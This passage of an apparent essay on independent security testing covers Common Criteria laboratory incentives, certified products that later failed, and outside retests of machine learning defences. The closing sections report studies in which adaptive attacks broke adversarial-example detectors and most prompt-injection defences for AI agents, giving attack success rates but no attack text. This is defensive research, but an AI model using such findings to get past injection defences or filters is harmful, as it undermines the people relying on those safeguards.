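If all four are true, strict laboratories lose customers to lenient ones and standards fall. The Cambridge researchers sent an early draft of this argument to the director of the UK's Common Criteria scheme. The director accepted that uncontrolled competition could lower standards, but maintained that Britain had the necessary controls.

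### Repeat business

Even a laboratory with a fixed fee may want the vendor's next contract. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain that those standards lose them business. This evidence is direct but not strong, because the laboratories are unnamed, there are no figures, and a firm that lost a client by being slow or expensive might also prefer to say it was too strict.

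Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes how such pressure could affect the search for vulnerabilities. Patel evaluated network and server products at an accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. The functional tests there follow a prescribed list, so skipping one would leave a visible gap. Nobody can prescribe the discovery of an unknown flaw, so the depth of the vulnerability search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. A laboratory could please a vendor by stopping early without breaking any rule. Patel cites the Cambridge critics on this point and had less personal experience of vulnerability searches than of other tests, so the paper offers a plausible mechanism but not a second observation of the problem.

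### What vendors want from a laboratory

According to Anderson, vendors look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, charges the least or finishes soonest. A vendor that wants a quick, cheap evaluation can easily end up with a careless one, even if it doesn't want one. In atsec's *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)*, the manager of a US laboratory reports that several clients, when discussing their choice of national scheme, wanted evaluations to take less time or money. The manager pointed out that a lower cost means less work, and therefore less scrutiny and less assurance.

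One of those clients chose a harder route because its customers had asked for a particular assurance level. Buyers can therefore push vendors towards stricter evaluations, but not when two laboratories award the same level after very different amounts of searching, because the certificates don't show the difference.

A sponsor can also avoid hard questions by choosing a laboratory that does not know enough to ask them. Anderson and Fuloria say this happened in Iceland, where the promoters of a national medical database chose a laboratory with little relevant expertise to evaluate their security target. Anderson had written a critique of the security target, so this is an opponent's account.

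### Can vendors tell which laboratories are easy?

In his textbook, Anderson claims that the strictness of evaluations varies widely between countries. He describes Germany as almost impossibly difficult, puts the Netherlands in the middle, and says that Spain and Hungary let their laboratories treat sponsors leniently. He also estimates that an evaluation costs perhaps three times as much in Germany as in Hungary, though the difference could partly reflect wages. He gives no data to support the ranking. He says nobody inside the system can say such things publicly without causing a diplomatic incident, which would explain the lack of evidence.

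Some differences between countries are documented. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certified products depend on one another, notes that the German and Dutch certifiers require regular re-evaluation of products built from other certified products. The oldest certificate in the chain must be re-evaluated every 18 months. One of atsec's clients obtained two certificates for one product because one scheme required an exact match to the protection profile and another allowed the vendor to exceed it. Vendors can read such rules before they choose, but it is less clear that they can tell a thorough laboratory from a hasty one under the same rules.

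Records of later vulnerabilities might help settle the matter. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, matched 5,356 current and expired Common Criteria certificates to a US government database of known vulnerabilities and found at least one vulnerability for 362. They also calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the level of evaluation and the vulnerabilities disclosed while the certificate was valid. A higher general assurance level had almost no relation to the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02) but was associated with less severe ones (−0.28). A higher level of vulnerability search was also associated with lower severity (−0.34). This may be because deeper evaluation prevents some serious flaws, or because more careful vendors choose it.

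These correlations compare levels, not countries or laboratories. The researchers' software extracts laboratory names from the reports, so someone could try to compare them, but the result would be hard to interpret. The database contained only two distinct vulnerabilities in certified smart cards, because that industry rarely reports flaws there. German and French vendors certify many smart cards, while American vendors certify many firewalls and routers. Germany could look strict only because the flaws in its products go unrecorded. A fairer test would be to send the same product, with known faults planted in it, to laboratories in several countries without telling them it was a test.

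The UK director answered that a single certifier worked with every British laboratory and kept their quality consistent. Scheme directors also talked regularly, and national schemes assessed one another. A single certifier should reduce what a vendor can gain by choosing among laboratories in one country, but it has less control over a vendor that goes abroad.

In some places, a single national certifier is also no longer the norm. TrustCB, a certifier based in the Netherlands, licenses a German laboratory for evaluations under EUCC and has provisionally licensed a French one. It lists the Dutch national scheme as closed except for maintenance. According to *Common Criteria Product Certification*, published by the laboratory company atsec, the company's Swedish branch runs a private certification body. Vendors may increasingly be able to choose the certifier as well as the laboratory, which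 would make peer assessments between certifiers more important.

### Does oversight make up for it?

The director's best argument was that a certifier takes part in every evaluation that leads to a certificate. The certifier confirms that the laboratory followed the process, that the security target is valid and that the vulnerability testing was appropriate. But the laboratory's report may not reveal that an evaluator stopped looking for vulnerabilities too soon.

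The director also pointed to accreditation. The UK's accreditation body, UKAS, regularly audits both the laboratories and the certifier. These audits provide little evidence about whether a particular search was thorough.

The sharpest disagreement was about licences. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, no matter how many vulnerabilities later turned up in products it had evaluated. The Cambridge researchers suspected that agencies were afraid of undermining confidence in the scheme. The director replied that the researchers had no evidence of this, that withdrawing a licence was a last resort, and that the lack of withdrawals could equally mean milder measures were working.

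The director was right that the number of withdrawals cannot settle this, because it would be zero both in a scheme whose laboratories all did good work and in one whose officials were afraid to punish anyone. Counts of warnings, rejected reports and retrained evaluators would help distinguish them, but the reply included none.

Anderson and Fuloria describe one case in which a government seems to have put confidence in the certification scheme ahead of road safety. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany were arguing with France about standards for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours at the wheel. Britain and Germany considered the French proposals insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the result, with some harm to road safety, rather than challenge it and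 cast doubt on its own licensed laboratories. This is one case told by critics, but it identifies a real conflict of interest, since a certifier that exposes a bad laboratory also damages its own reputation.

Anderson wrote in 2020 that the withdrawal of a laboratory's licence had still "never happened", and there seems to be no publicly reported case in Common Criteria since. Laboratories in other fields have lost their accreditation, at least for a time. The best-documented case comes from US voting machines, where NVLAP, the part of NIST that accredits Common Criteria and cryptographic laboratories, also accredited the testing laboratories.

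NIST's *NVLAP Suspends Accreditation of SysTest Labs 10-28-08* (2008) explains why NVLAP suspended the laboratory's accreditation for voting systems. In August 2008 NVLAP had warned SysTest about poorly documented test methods, unqualified testers and improper assurances to manufacturers about results. In October, eight officials and experts spent up to three days watching the laboratory work. The testers appeared to be running the tests for the first time, and three test methods failed because of procedural errors, testers' mistakes or unfamiliarity with the equipment. SysTest staff had also given a client the impression that its equipment would pass. The laboratory called this an isolated and unintended incident, and SysTest Labs (2008) disputed the finding about assurances. NIST later reinstated the accreditation.

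The SysTest case supports both sides. The laboratory seems to have told a paying client what it wanted to hear, as the critics would predict. But the overseers noticed, partly because the voting-system certifier had found problems in SysTest's reports, and a temporary suspension led SysTest to make changes that satisfied the accreditor. Accreditors also impose sanctions fairly often. UKAS's *Sanctions* lists 19 organisations, three of them testing laboratories, that UKAS suspended completely between April and June 2026, and one testing laboratory whose accreditation it withdrew. These figures cover every field UKAS works in, so they show that it is willing to act, but not that it has acted against a security laboratory.

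### A PIN terminal that no certifier had reviewed

The draft that prompted the director's reply was about PIN entry devices, the terminals where shoppers type their card PINs. A criminal who records the PIN and the card details can copy the card's magnetic stripe and use the copy in cash machines that do not read chips. The protection profile for these terminals therefore required them to resist the addition of a tapping device. According to Anderson and Fuloria, tampering with a single terminal was supposed to cost at least $25,000.

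The Cambridge researchers tested two of the most common terminal models and found both easy to defeat. On one, the Ingenico i3300, an attacker could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line carrying unencrypted PINs and card details. A compartment at the back of the terminal had room for a tapping device. Murdoch and colleagues say that criminals were already using similar attacks before the researchers published their work.

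Vendors advertised that the terminal had passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers asked for the laboratory's name and the certification report, both of which should be public under Common Criteria, but got neither. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government certifier had been involved. APACS, the British banks' trade association, had sponsored the evaluations and kept the results and the laboratory's name confidential. It called the terminals "Common Criteria evaluated" and avoided the word "certified", a distinction that few shopkeepers or cardholders would notice.

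The UK director asked the researchers to make clear that neither device had a certificate. The director explained that the British certifier knew nothing about the devices, and that anyone may use the published criteria for a private evaluation. The correction was fair. Although the case cannot show that certifiers fail to catch bad evaluations, because no certifier reviewed the work, it does show that a licence and accreditation were not enough on their own. The laboratory had the right to do Common Criteria work and reason to fear losing it, but secrecy removed most of that fear because outsiders could not connect the laboratory with the flaw.

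The critics blame the certifier for not stopping others from using the scheme's name for evaluations it had never seen. Anderson and Fuloria say a private company would have defended its trademark.

The case also complicates the argument about payment, because the banks' association, not the terminal's manufacturer, sponsored the evaluation. Anderson and Fuloria report that banks could often pass fraud losses to customers and shops by arguing that whoever used the right PIN must have been the cardholder or someone the cardholder had helped. This gave the banks less reason to want a strict evaluation. Having someone other than the vendor pay does little good if the new sponsor does not bear the losses either.

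### Failures that buyers never hear about

A Common Criteria evaluation that runs into problems rarely ends with a public verdict of "fail". According to Patel, if a security target lists twelve encryption options and the evaluator finds only nine, the vendor tends to amend the target. If the product lacks a required feature, the vendor tends to release new firmware, renegotiate what it claims, or abandon the evaluation.

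Some changes to what is evaluated appear in public documents. Patel cites one published security target whose revision history records a change to the product's boundary in response to the certifier's questions, and another in which the vendor removed requirements and later added components. Such amendments can make a claim more accurate. But an abandoned evaluation may leave no public record, so a later pass from another laboratory can look like a first attempt.

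Even withdrawn certificates have been hard to identify from public records. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year but could not tell whether they had been withdrawn. Only two of these had a known vulnerability.

The earlier example of 1,000 defences, of which 100 are sound, illustrates what hidden failures do to a buyer's confidence. An outside laboratory passes 95% of sound defences and 20% of weak ones, so a pass raises the chance that a defence is sound from 10% to about 35%. Now suppose that vendors may try up to three laboratories and show only a pass. The chance that a weak defence gets through at least once is

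1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or about 49%.

Almost every sound defence also gets through. The passes arrive as follows:

| Laboratory that gave the pass | Sound defences | Weak defences | Chance that the defence is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95 | 180 | 35% |
| Second, after one failure | 4.75 | 144 | 3% |
| Third, after two failures | 0.24 | 115 | 0.2% |
| Any of the three | 100 | 439 | 19% |

A buyer who sees only the pass has to use the last row, so the chance drops from about 35% to about 19%. Honest vendors whose products passed on the first attempt also suffer, because buyers cannot distinguish them from the rest. If buyers could see every attempt, they could apply the 35% figure to a first-attempt pass and largely ignore a pass that followed a failure.

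The calculation assumes that the three laboratories make their mistakes independently. A vendor would gain less by shopping around if the laboratories tended to miss the same weaknesses. If all three used the same attacks and made the same mistakes, a defence that failed at one would fail at all of them, and the figure would stay at 35%.

Few vendors would pay for three full Common Criteria evaluations, since each can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a vendor that knows the market can go straight to a lenient laboratory. If that laboratory passes every sound defence and 49% of weak ones, buyers should again have only about 19% confidence that a defence it passes is sound, and the vendor has no failed attempt to disclose. A register of attempts would therefore address repeated tries, but not a vendor choosing a lenient laboratory first.

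The US voting-machine scheme only partly limits the manufacturer's choice of laboratory. The manufacturer makes the first choice but must then stay with that one laboratory throughout the evaluation. Route Fifty's *EAC halts certification of e-voting system* (2007) reports that the certifier, the Election Assistance Commission, stopped the certification of a Sequoia system because the company had named one laboratory and listed two others as subcontractors. The commission's testing director wrote that "even the appearance of manufacturer influence over the testing process is unacceptable".

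### A trial with pollution auditors

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that varies who pays security laboratories. The closest evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked on the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

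Gujarat's more polluting plants had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants chose and paid the auditors, and the regulator did little with the reports because it did not believe them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

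The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers chose the auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Central payment:** auditors got a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work.
- **Back-checks:** engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
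- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors also reported pollution readings 50% to 70% higher. Actual emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, apparently because plants realised that the regulator would now get better information.

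Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two sets. The new rules therefore changed how the same auditors behaved and did not just bring in more honest ones. This supports the premise that letting clients choose and pay their auditors can distort reports. It also shows that rotation and the threat of decertification can fail when nobody checks the auditors' work.

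The trial tested the four changes as one package, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect of its own. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee without checks would leave room for bribes. Checks would do less if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients, and random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for measurements.

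The size of the effect probably does not carry over to security laboratories. Certifiers read evaluation reports more carefully than Gujarat's regulator did, and the old audits were so cheap that some involved very little auditing. Checking is also harder in security, because a second team searching for vulnerabilities may miss the same flaw as the first, whereas a second team measuring the same chimney gets a number that can be compared with the original.

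Random back-checks could still discourage a laboratory from stopping its evaluation early. EUCC's yearly reviews are less independent than Gujarat's back-checks because the original certifier does them with help from the original laboratory.

### Credit ratings and vehicle inspections

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of how this affects ratings. The study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. This comes close to testing what happens when the people who rely on a rating pay for it, but the agencies may also have differed in other ways, such as their methods.

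Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The study bears on managerial independence, since both teams had the same employer and source of income. The monitoring team may also have benefited from later information.

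In a 2013 study of about 28 million vehicle emissions tests, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues found that inspection stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. These results suggest that adding laboratories can lower standards when the party under inspection chooses among them. The study did not test a remedy.

Competition between certifiers may do less harm if the buyer chooses the certifier. Anderson and Fuloria recommend this for industrial control systems, where the company that runs a power station or refinery bears much of the loss if an attacker gets in. They see no problem with such companies choosing among several certifiers, and cite Shell, which agreed to promote one firm's security certificate in its purchasing requirements. The proposal suits buyers who are large, are well informed and will pay for a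 failure themselves, but cardholders who rely on a PIN terminal meet none of these conditions.

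## Independent testing against the wrong threats or the wrong parts

Even if buyers chose and paid the laboratory, it would test only the parts of the product and the threats that the evaluation covers. An impartial laboratory can therefore correctly certify a product that is insecure in use. Patel notes that a product can get a certificate even if nobody examined its most-used features. The criteria may also leave out a real threat, or attackers may find a method that no evaluator had thought of.

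### Certified hardware with uncertified software

The IBM 4758 was a card costing about $4,000 that fitted inside a PC and protected encryption keys, mainly for banks. IBM introduced it in August 1997. In November 1998 it received the first validation at Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-1, which was the version of the standard then in force. These dates come from the sec-certs copy of IBM's security policy for a later model.

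The card's software had four layers, numbered 0 to 3. NIST's *Certificate #35* covers the hardware and layers 0 and 1, which started the card and controlled what was loaded above them. A separate validation in November 2000 added layer 2, the operating system, at Level 3 overall, according to a listing by Cryptsoft. Neither certificate covered layer 3, where banks ran an IBM program called the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA).

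The CCA was meant to stop any one person from obtaining the most sensitive keys. In 2001, about three years after the Level 4 certificate, researchers at the University of Cambridge found that one person could extract those keys by combining commands that the CCA allowed separately. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (Clayton and Bond, 2001) describes the attack, which left the tamper-resistant case intact. Only cards running the CCA were vulnerable, according to the university's FAQ. In February 2002, Arnold (2002), of IBM, announced on a security mailing list that IBM had fixed the flaw to the researchers' satisfaction and that nobody had reported a real attack by this method.

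The certifier had no reason to withdraw the certificate, because the flaw was outside its scope. NIST now lists the certificate as historical, but only because it has retired all certificates under FIPS 140-1. IBM's security policy described the certified platform as secure "no matter what is loaded into Layer 2 and Layer 3", while acknowledging that an application might expose its own key. That claim is defensible for the platform, but a bank also needed the application to be secure. Anderson and Fuloria write that most of IBM's customers did not realise the certificate did not cover the software. They offer no survey to support this, and Anderson belonged to the group that attacked the card.

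A narrow scope can be sensible. Patel describes evaluations that stalled because the vendor had included other companies' components and could not supply evidence about them. But vendors can also narrow the scope to avoid awkward tests. For example, a vendor can declare that the customer's network will check users' identities, which turns a security function into an untested assumption. Janovsky and colleagues cite a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the local network. Anderson and Fuloria add that the evaluation of Windows NT covered only workstations without disks, which few customers used.

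Murdoch and colleagues point to a remedy that predates all of these schemes. The Ware Report, written for the US Department of Defense in 1970, proposed certifying each installation as well as the product's design, which is all that Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certify. Inspectors would check the hardware, software and working procedures where the product is used. At a bank, such an inspection would have had to include the CCA, although the inspectors might still have missed the flaw.

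### Locks that resist picking but not bumping

Two American standards for high-security locks, UL 437 and BHMA 156.30, require a lock to resist picking for a set time. Anderson and Fuloria reported in 2009 that neither required resistance to bumping, a technique that jolts a lock's pins out of the way instead of moving them one at a time. Most high-security locks on the market had turned out to be easy to open with bumping or similar methods. A laboratory could therefore run the picking test honestly and correctly pass a lock that was easy to bump open.

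Anderson and Fuloria complain that vendors had in effect written the standards, choosing threats that their locks could already withstand. This is easy to believe of the BHMA standard, since BHMA is the trade association for makers of locks and door fittings. It is less obvious for UL, which began in 1894 by testing fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry. UL responded by setting up a task force to rewrite its standards for locks, safes, vaults and cash machines. Anderson and Fuloria do not report when the standards' writers first learned of bumping, so the writers may have omitted it out of ignorance or by choice.

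### Who writes the criteria

In Common Criteria, the same complaint concerns protection profiles, the shared lists of threats and requirements for a type of product. Anderson and Fuloria argue that evaluators too often test what the vendor wants tested instead of what the customer needs. Their main example is the European Union's law on electronic signatures. They write that, after strong lobbying by vendors, the profiles for signing devices were designed around smart cards. A smart card has no screen, so its owner relies on a PC to show what the card is about to sign. If an attacker controls the PC, the card can sign the wrong document even though it works exactly as certified.

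Vendors belong in this work because they know what the technology can do, and a profile written without them might demand something that no product can deliver. The usual reply to the complaint is therefore to make them share the work. In a **collaborative protection profile**, vendors, laboratories and government certifiers write the requirements together, and much of the discussion is public. Janovsky and colleagues note that profiles are now more often written jointly than by a single vendor.

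These profiles also limit the vendor's freedom through "exact conformance", which the US scheme requires. A product must meet its profile's requirements with nothing added or removed, so buyers can compare products of the same type. Outsiders can follow disputes over what a requirement means. Patel cites a series of public decisions on how to prove that a device has erased its keys from flash memory, which may keep old copies of data.

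Collaborative profiles work well against a single vendor's tailoring of the criteria, but less well against weaknesses that all the vendors share. A profile has to suit every product in its category, and Patel observes that its tests tend towards what all of those products can do. If no product resists a certain attack, every vendor involved has the same reason to leave it out. Evaluations under these profiles also usually include only a basic search for vulnerabilities.

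### Attacks that evaluators did not foresee

Infineon, a German company, makes security chips for identity cards, login devices and computers. Some of these chips used a shortcut to find the large prime numbers needed for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. The shortcut came into use around 2010, according to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified the shortcut as part of a larger software library. Infineon says nobody found a mathematical weakness in the shortcut during certification.

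Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, working with a company and an Italian university, did find a flaw. They reported it to Infineon on 1 February 2017, according to Qualys, about seven years after the shortcut came into use. CRoCS's *ROCA*, on the discoverers' own site, explains that the flaw let an attacker work out a secret key from the matching public key. Infineon said this would take an average of 50 years on one processor, or one month on 600, for a common key length. Keys from the affected chips also had a recognisable statistical pattern, which evaluators could in principle have noticed if they had thought to look for it.

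Infineon developed a replacement with the researchers, its customers and BSI, and submitted it for certification. Warning users went less well. Janovsky and colleagues, two of whom had helped to discover ROCA, write that an Austrian organisation sent a notice to all EU members in June 2017. The notice named two certified products, but Estonia's identity card used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the card. The government later decided to suspend about 760,000 cards, SecurityWeek reported.

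Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found a second, longer-lasting flaw in Infineon's library. The time one calculation took varied slightly with a secret value. An attacker with about €10,000 worth of equipment and a few minutes' access to a login device could measure the variation and later make a working copy of the device. Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations and almost 30 reviews of smaller changes. About a third of these evaluations, those for chips that protect computers, tested resistance only to moderately capable attackers, while the rest tested it against highly capable ones.

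If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be

0.95⁸⁰ = 0.017, or about 1.7%.

Either the chance per evaluation was much lower than 5% or the evaluations were not independent. Both are plausible. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually repeats a product's evaluation, and its staff may well look in the same places each time.

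More access would not have solved the problem, since the laboratories could already read the source code. Roche could not, but he had more time. He started in early 2022, gave up in 2023, then resumed in 2024 and demonstrated the attack that spring. He also practised on a similar smart card whose keys he could choose. But when Infineon offered him a repaired chip to check, he declined because he could not verify the repair without the source code, and he left that to the certification laboratory.

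Roche reported the vulnerability to Infineon, two affected vendors and the German and French certifiers in April 2024. Infineon had a working fix by July, and Roche published in September. BSI then issued three new certificates for Infineon computer security chips with updated software and continued to examine other products, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. BSI told heise online that manufacturers would inform their own customers where necessary. Estonia's experience with ROCA suggests that such a chain of warnings can fail.

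### After a patch or a new attack

A new attack can undermine a certificate even if the product stays the same. Once someone publishes an attack, others no longer need the time and skill to discover it, so its attack potential score may fall to a level that the product was supposed to resist.

A certificate applies only to one exact version of a product. Patel explains that when a vendor releases a security patch, users must either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw.

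Common Criteria lets a vendor avoid a full re-evaluation after a minor change to a certified product. The vendor explains the effects of the change in an impact analysis, and the certifier can then extend the certificate, a process called **certificate maintenance**. This is quicker than a re-evaluation, but it leaves more of the judgement to the vendor.

Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products in which someone had disclosed a vulnerability after certification. One update left the vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions so that users would keep it switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several dismissed vulnerabilities as outside the scope of the evaluation and gave the reasons only in the unpublished impact analysis, so buyers could not check whether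 they were sound. Janovsky and colleagues want certifiers to publish these analyses and to explain why a certificate ended early.

Withdrawing a certificate, as EUCC requires when a vendor cannot repair an exploitable flaw, warns new buyers but does not fix products already in use. Most of the chips affected by EUCLEAK, for example, cannot receive new software. Yubico, which makes the login devices that Roche attacked, switched to its own library in May 2024, but devices it had already sold remain vulnerable.

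Users can also overreact to a withdrawal, since a certificate that is either valid or withdrawn cannot show that a device is still worth using. Roche advises people to keep using the affected devices, because stolen passwords are a much more common danger than an attacker with a laboratory.

### Comparing certified and uncertified products

These cases are famous because certified products failed. They do not prove that certification is useless, because nobody has counted how often comparable uncertified products fail. Evaluators may also have found many flaws that vendors fixed before certification, and outsiders rarely hear about those.

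Janovsky and colleagues come closest to a comparison for Common Criteria. They found that the most common types of weakness in certified products resembled those in open-source software, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The eight most common types in an earlier study of open-source projects were all among the top 15 in certified products. They compared the types of flaws and not their number, so certified products could still have far fewer of each.

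They also found that 59% of the vulnerabilities they matched to certified products became public after certification. The other 41% were already public, though the certified version may have included a patch. The researchers matched products and vulnerabilities automatically and could not always tell whether the flaw was in the part the laboratory had examined.

One study did compare certified and uncertified groups, but it concerned websites. Anderson and Fuloria report that in 2006 Ben Edelman found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, an industry scheme that vouched for their trustworthiness, were more than twice as likely to be malicious as randomly chosen sites. This was probably because dishonest operators had more reason to buy a seal, which cost them less than changing their behaviour, and not because the seal made sites worse.

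Similar selection could distort a comparison of security products in either direction. Careful vendors may be more willing to seek certification, which would make certified products look better. Researchers may prefer to attack well-known certified chips, which would expose more of their flaws and make them look worse. A fair study would give certified and uncertified products of the same type to the same testers, with the same time and access, and count the flaws they found.

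## Machine learning defences tested by their authors and by others

Certifiers rarely publish a second test of the same product, but machine learning researchers often retest one another's defences. Outsiders download a published defence or rebuild it from its description, then attack it under the conditions its authors set. The defence nearly always does worse than its authors reported. It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the testers' independence, because outsiders usually also use stronger attacks.

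### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Most of the early retests concerned image classifiers. Developers of these classifiers report accuracy under attack, where higher is better. This is the share of images a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting altered images. They took the methods from the first seven papers on the subject rather than picking out weak ones. Attackers who knew the method could evade all ten. Five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that one detector caught 99% of the images altered by simple attacks. When they tried a stronger attack that was not designed to avoid detection, the best version of the detector they could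 train caught 81% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary ones.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical proof. The researchers broke six completely and one partly.

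The two defences that held up used adversarial training, in which developers train the model on altered images until it labels them correctly. Their authors had already tested them with strong attacks. One of the two papers reported only 16% accuracy under attack, and the outsiders measured 15%. A third defence combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding images. Its accuracy fell from a reported 80% to 30% when outsiders tested it, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

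By 2020 nearly all authors tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose 13 defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported the results for all 13. Every one did worse than its authors had claimed. Four examples, all on small colour photographs, show the range:

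| Defence | Accuracy under attack, authors' test | Accuracy under attack, outsiders' test |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup Inference | About 57% | 44% |

The model behind Mixup Inference scored 42.5% without the defence, so almost all of the reported benefit disappeared.

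### Twelve defences for language models

The study by Nasr and colleagues that broke MetaSecAlign appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Of the 12 defences it covers, some change the prompt, some retrain the model, some filter inputs or outputs, and some use a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

The researchers tested seven add-on defences on AgentDojo with several language models. The table gives attack success rates, so a lower figure means a better defence. The static attack is a single standard text supplied with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is an automated search with up to 800 tries per case.

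| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

MetaSecAlign is a complete model, so it is not in the table. The outsiders tested the other four defences separately. Their attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, up to 98% of the time against RPO, and in every case tried against StruQ. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that the defence missed almost no attacks. The outsiders got past it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

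The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. Authors who tested only on that model could have reported a perfect score for a defence that had no effect. Similarly, the static attack's 1% success rate against Spotlighting came from pairing Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, which by itself allowed only 5% of the attacks to succeed. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely changed the static attack's success rate.

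Some defences helped. PIGuard cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks the system completed also fell, from 74% to 39%.

The human competition offered $20,000 in prizes and covered five of the defences. The organisers did not tell participants whether a defence was in place, but participants could revise their texts after seeing how the system responded. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

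These counts are hard to turn into reliable rates. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 29% without it. The defence probably did not help the attackers, because the participants' skill varied widely and some may have kept resubmitting similar texts. The organisers also tested each defence on only one pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal.

The participants beat the automated search as a group but did less well individually. Only three attempted all 29 scenarios in the comparison. One succeeded in 75% of them, more than the search's 69%, and the other two did worse than the search.

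### Other tests since 2025

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on two small language models in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They rebuilt the defences themselves, so both the "before" and "after" figures are theirs. On one model, ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time without a defence and 12% with one of the defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both models. The main comparison doesn't include adaptive attacks on the undefended models, so it can't show whether a defence helped a little or not at all.

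Another retest found a smaller gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the success rates of the best static and best adaptive attacks against each of several defences. On one small model, the average rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against a group of defences including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, well below the rates that Nasr and colleagues measured. The researchers were proposing a rival defence, so they had a reason to make the others look weak. The lower rates probably reflect different models and weaker attacks, so an outside test does not establish a single true rate.

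*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests seven AI agents that browse the web, without adding separate published defences. Fixed attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise the text and try up to 64 times, success rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. The ranking of agents under fixed attacks was also misleading. Kimi K2 looked safer than Sonnet 5, with attack success rates of 0.59% and 2.05%, but adaptive attacks succeeded on 95% of tasks for Kimi K2 and 31% for Sonnet 5.

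Part of that rise could come simply from having more tries. If each try had an independent 4% chance, the chance of at least one success in 64 would be

1 − 0.96⁶⁴ = 0.927, or about 93%.

This is close to the adaptive rate for the agent that started at 4%. But the same calculation for Kimi K2 gives only about 32%, so revising the text must have mattered too.

### Defences that held

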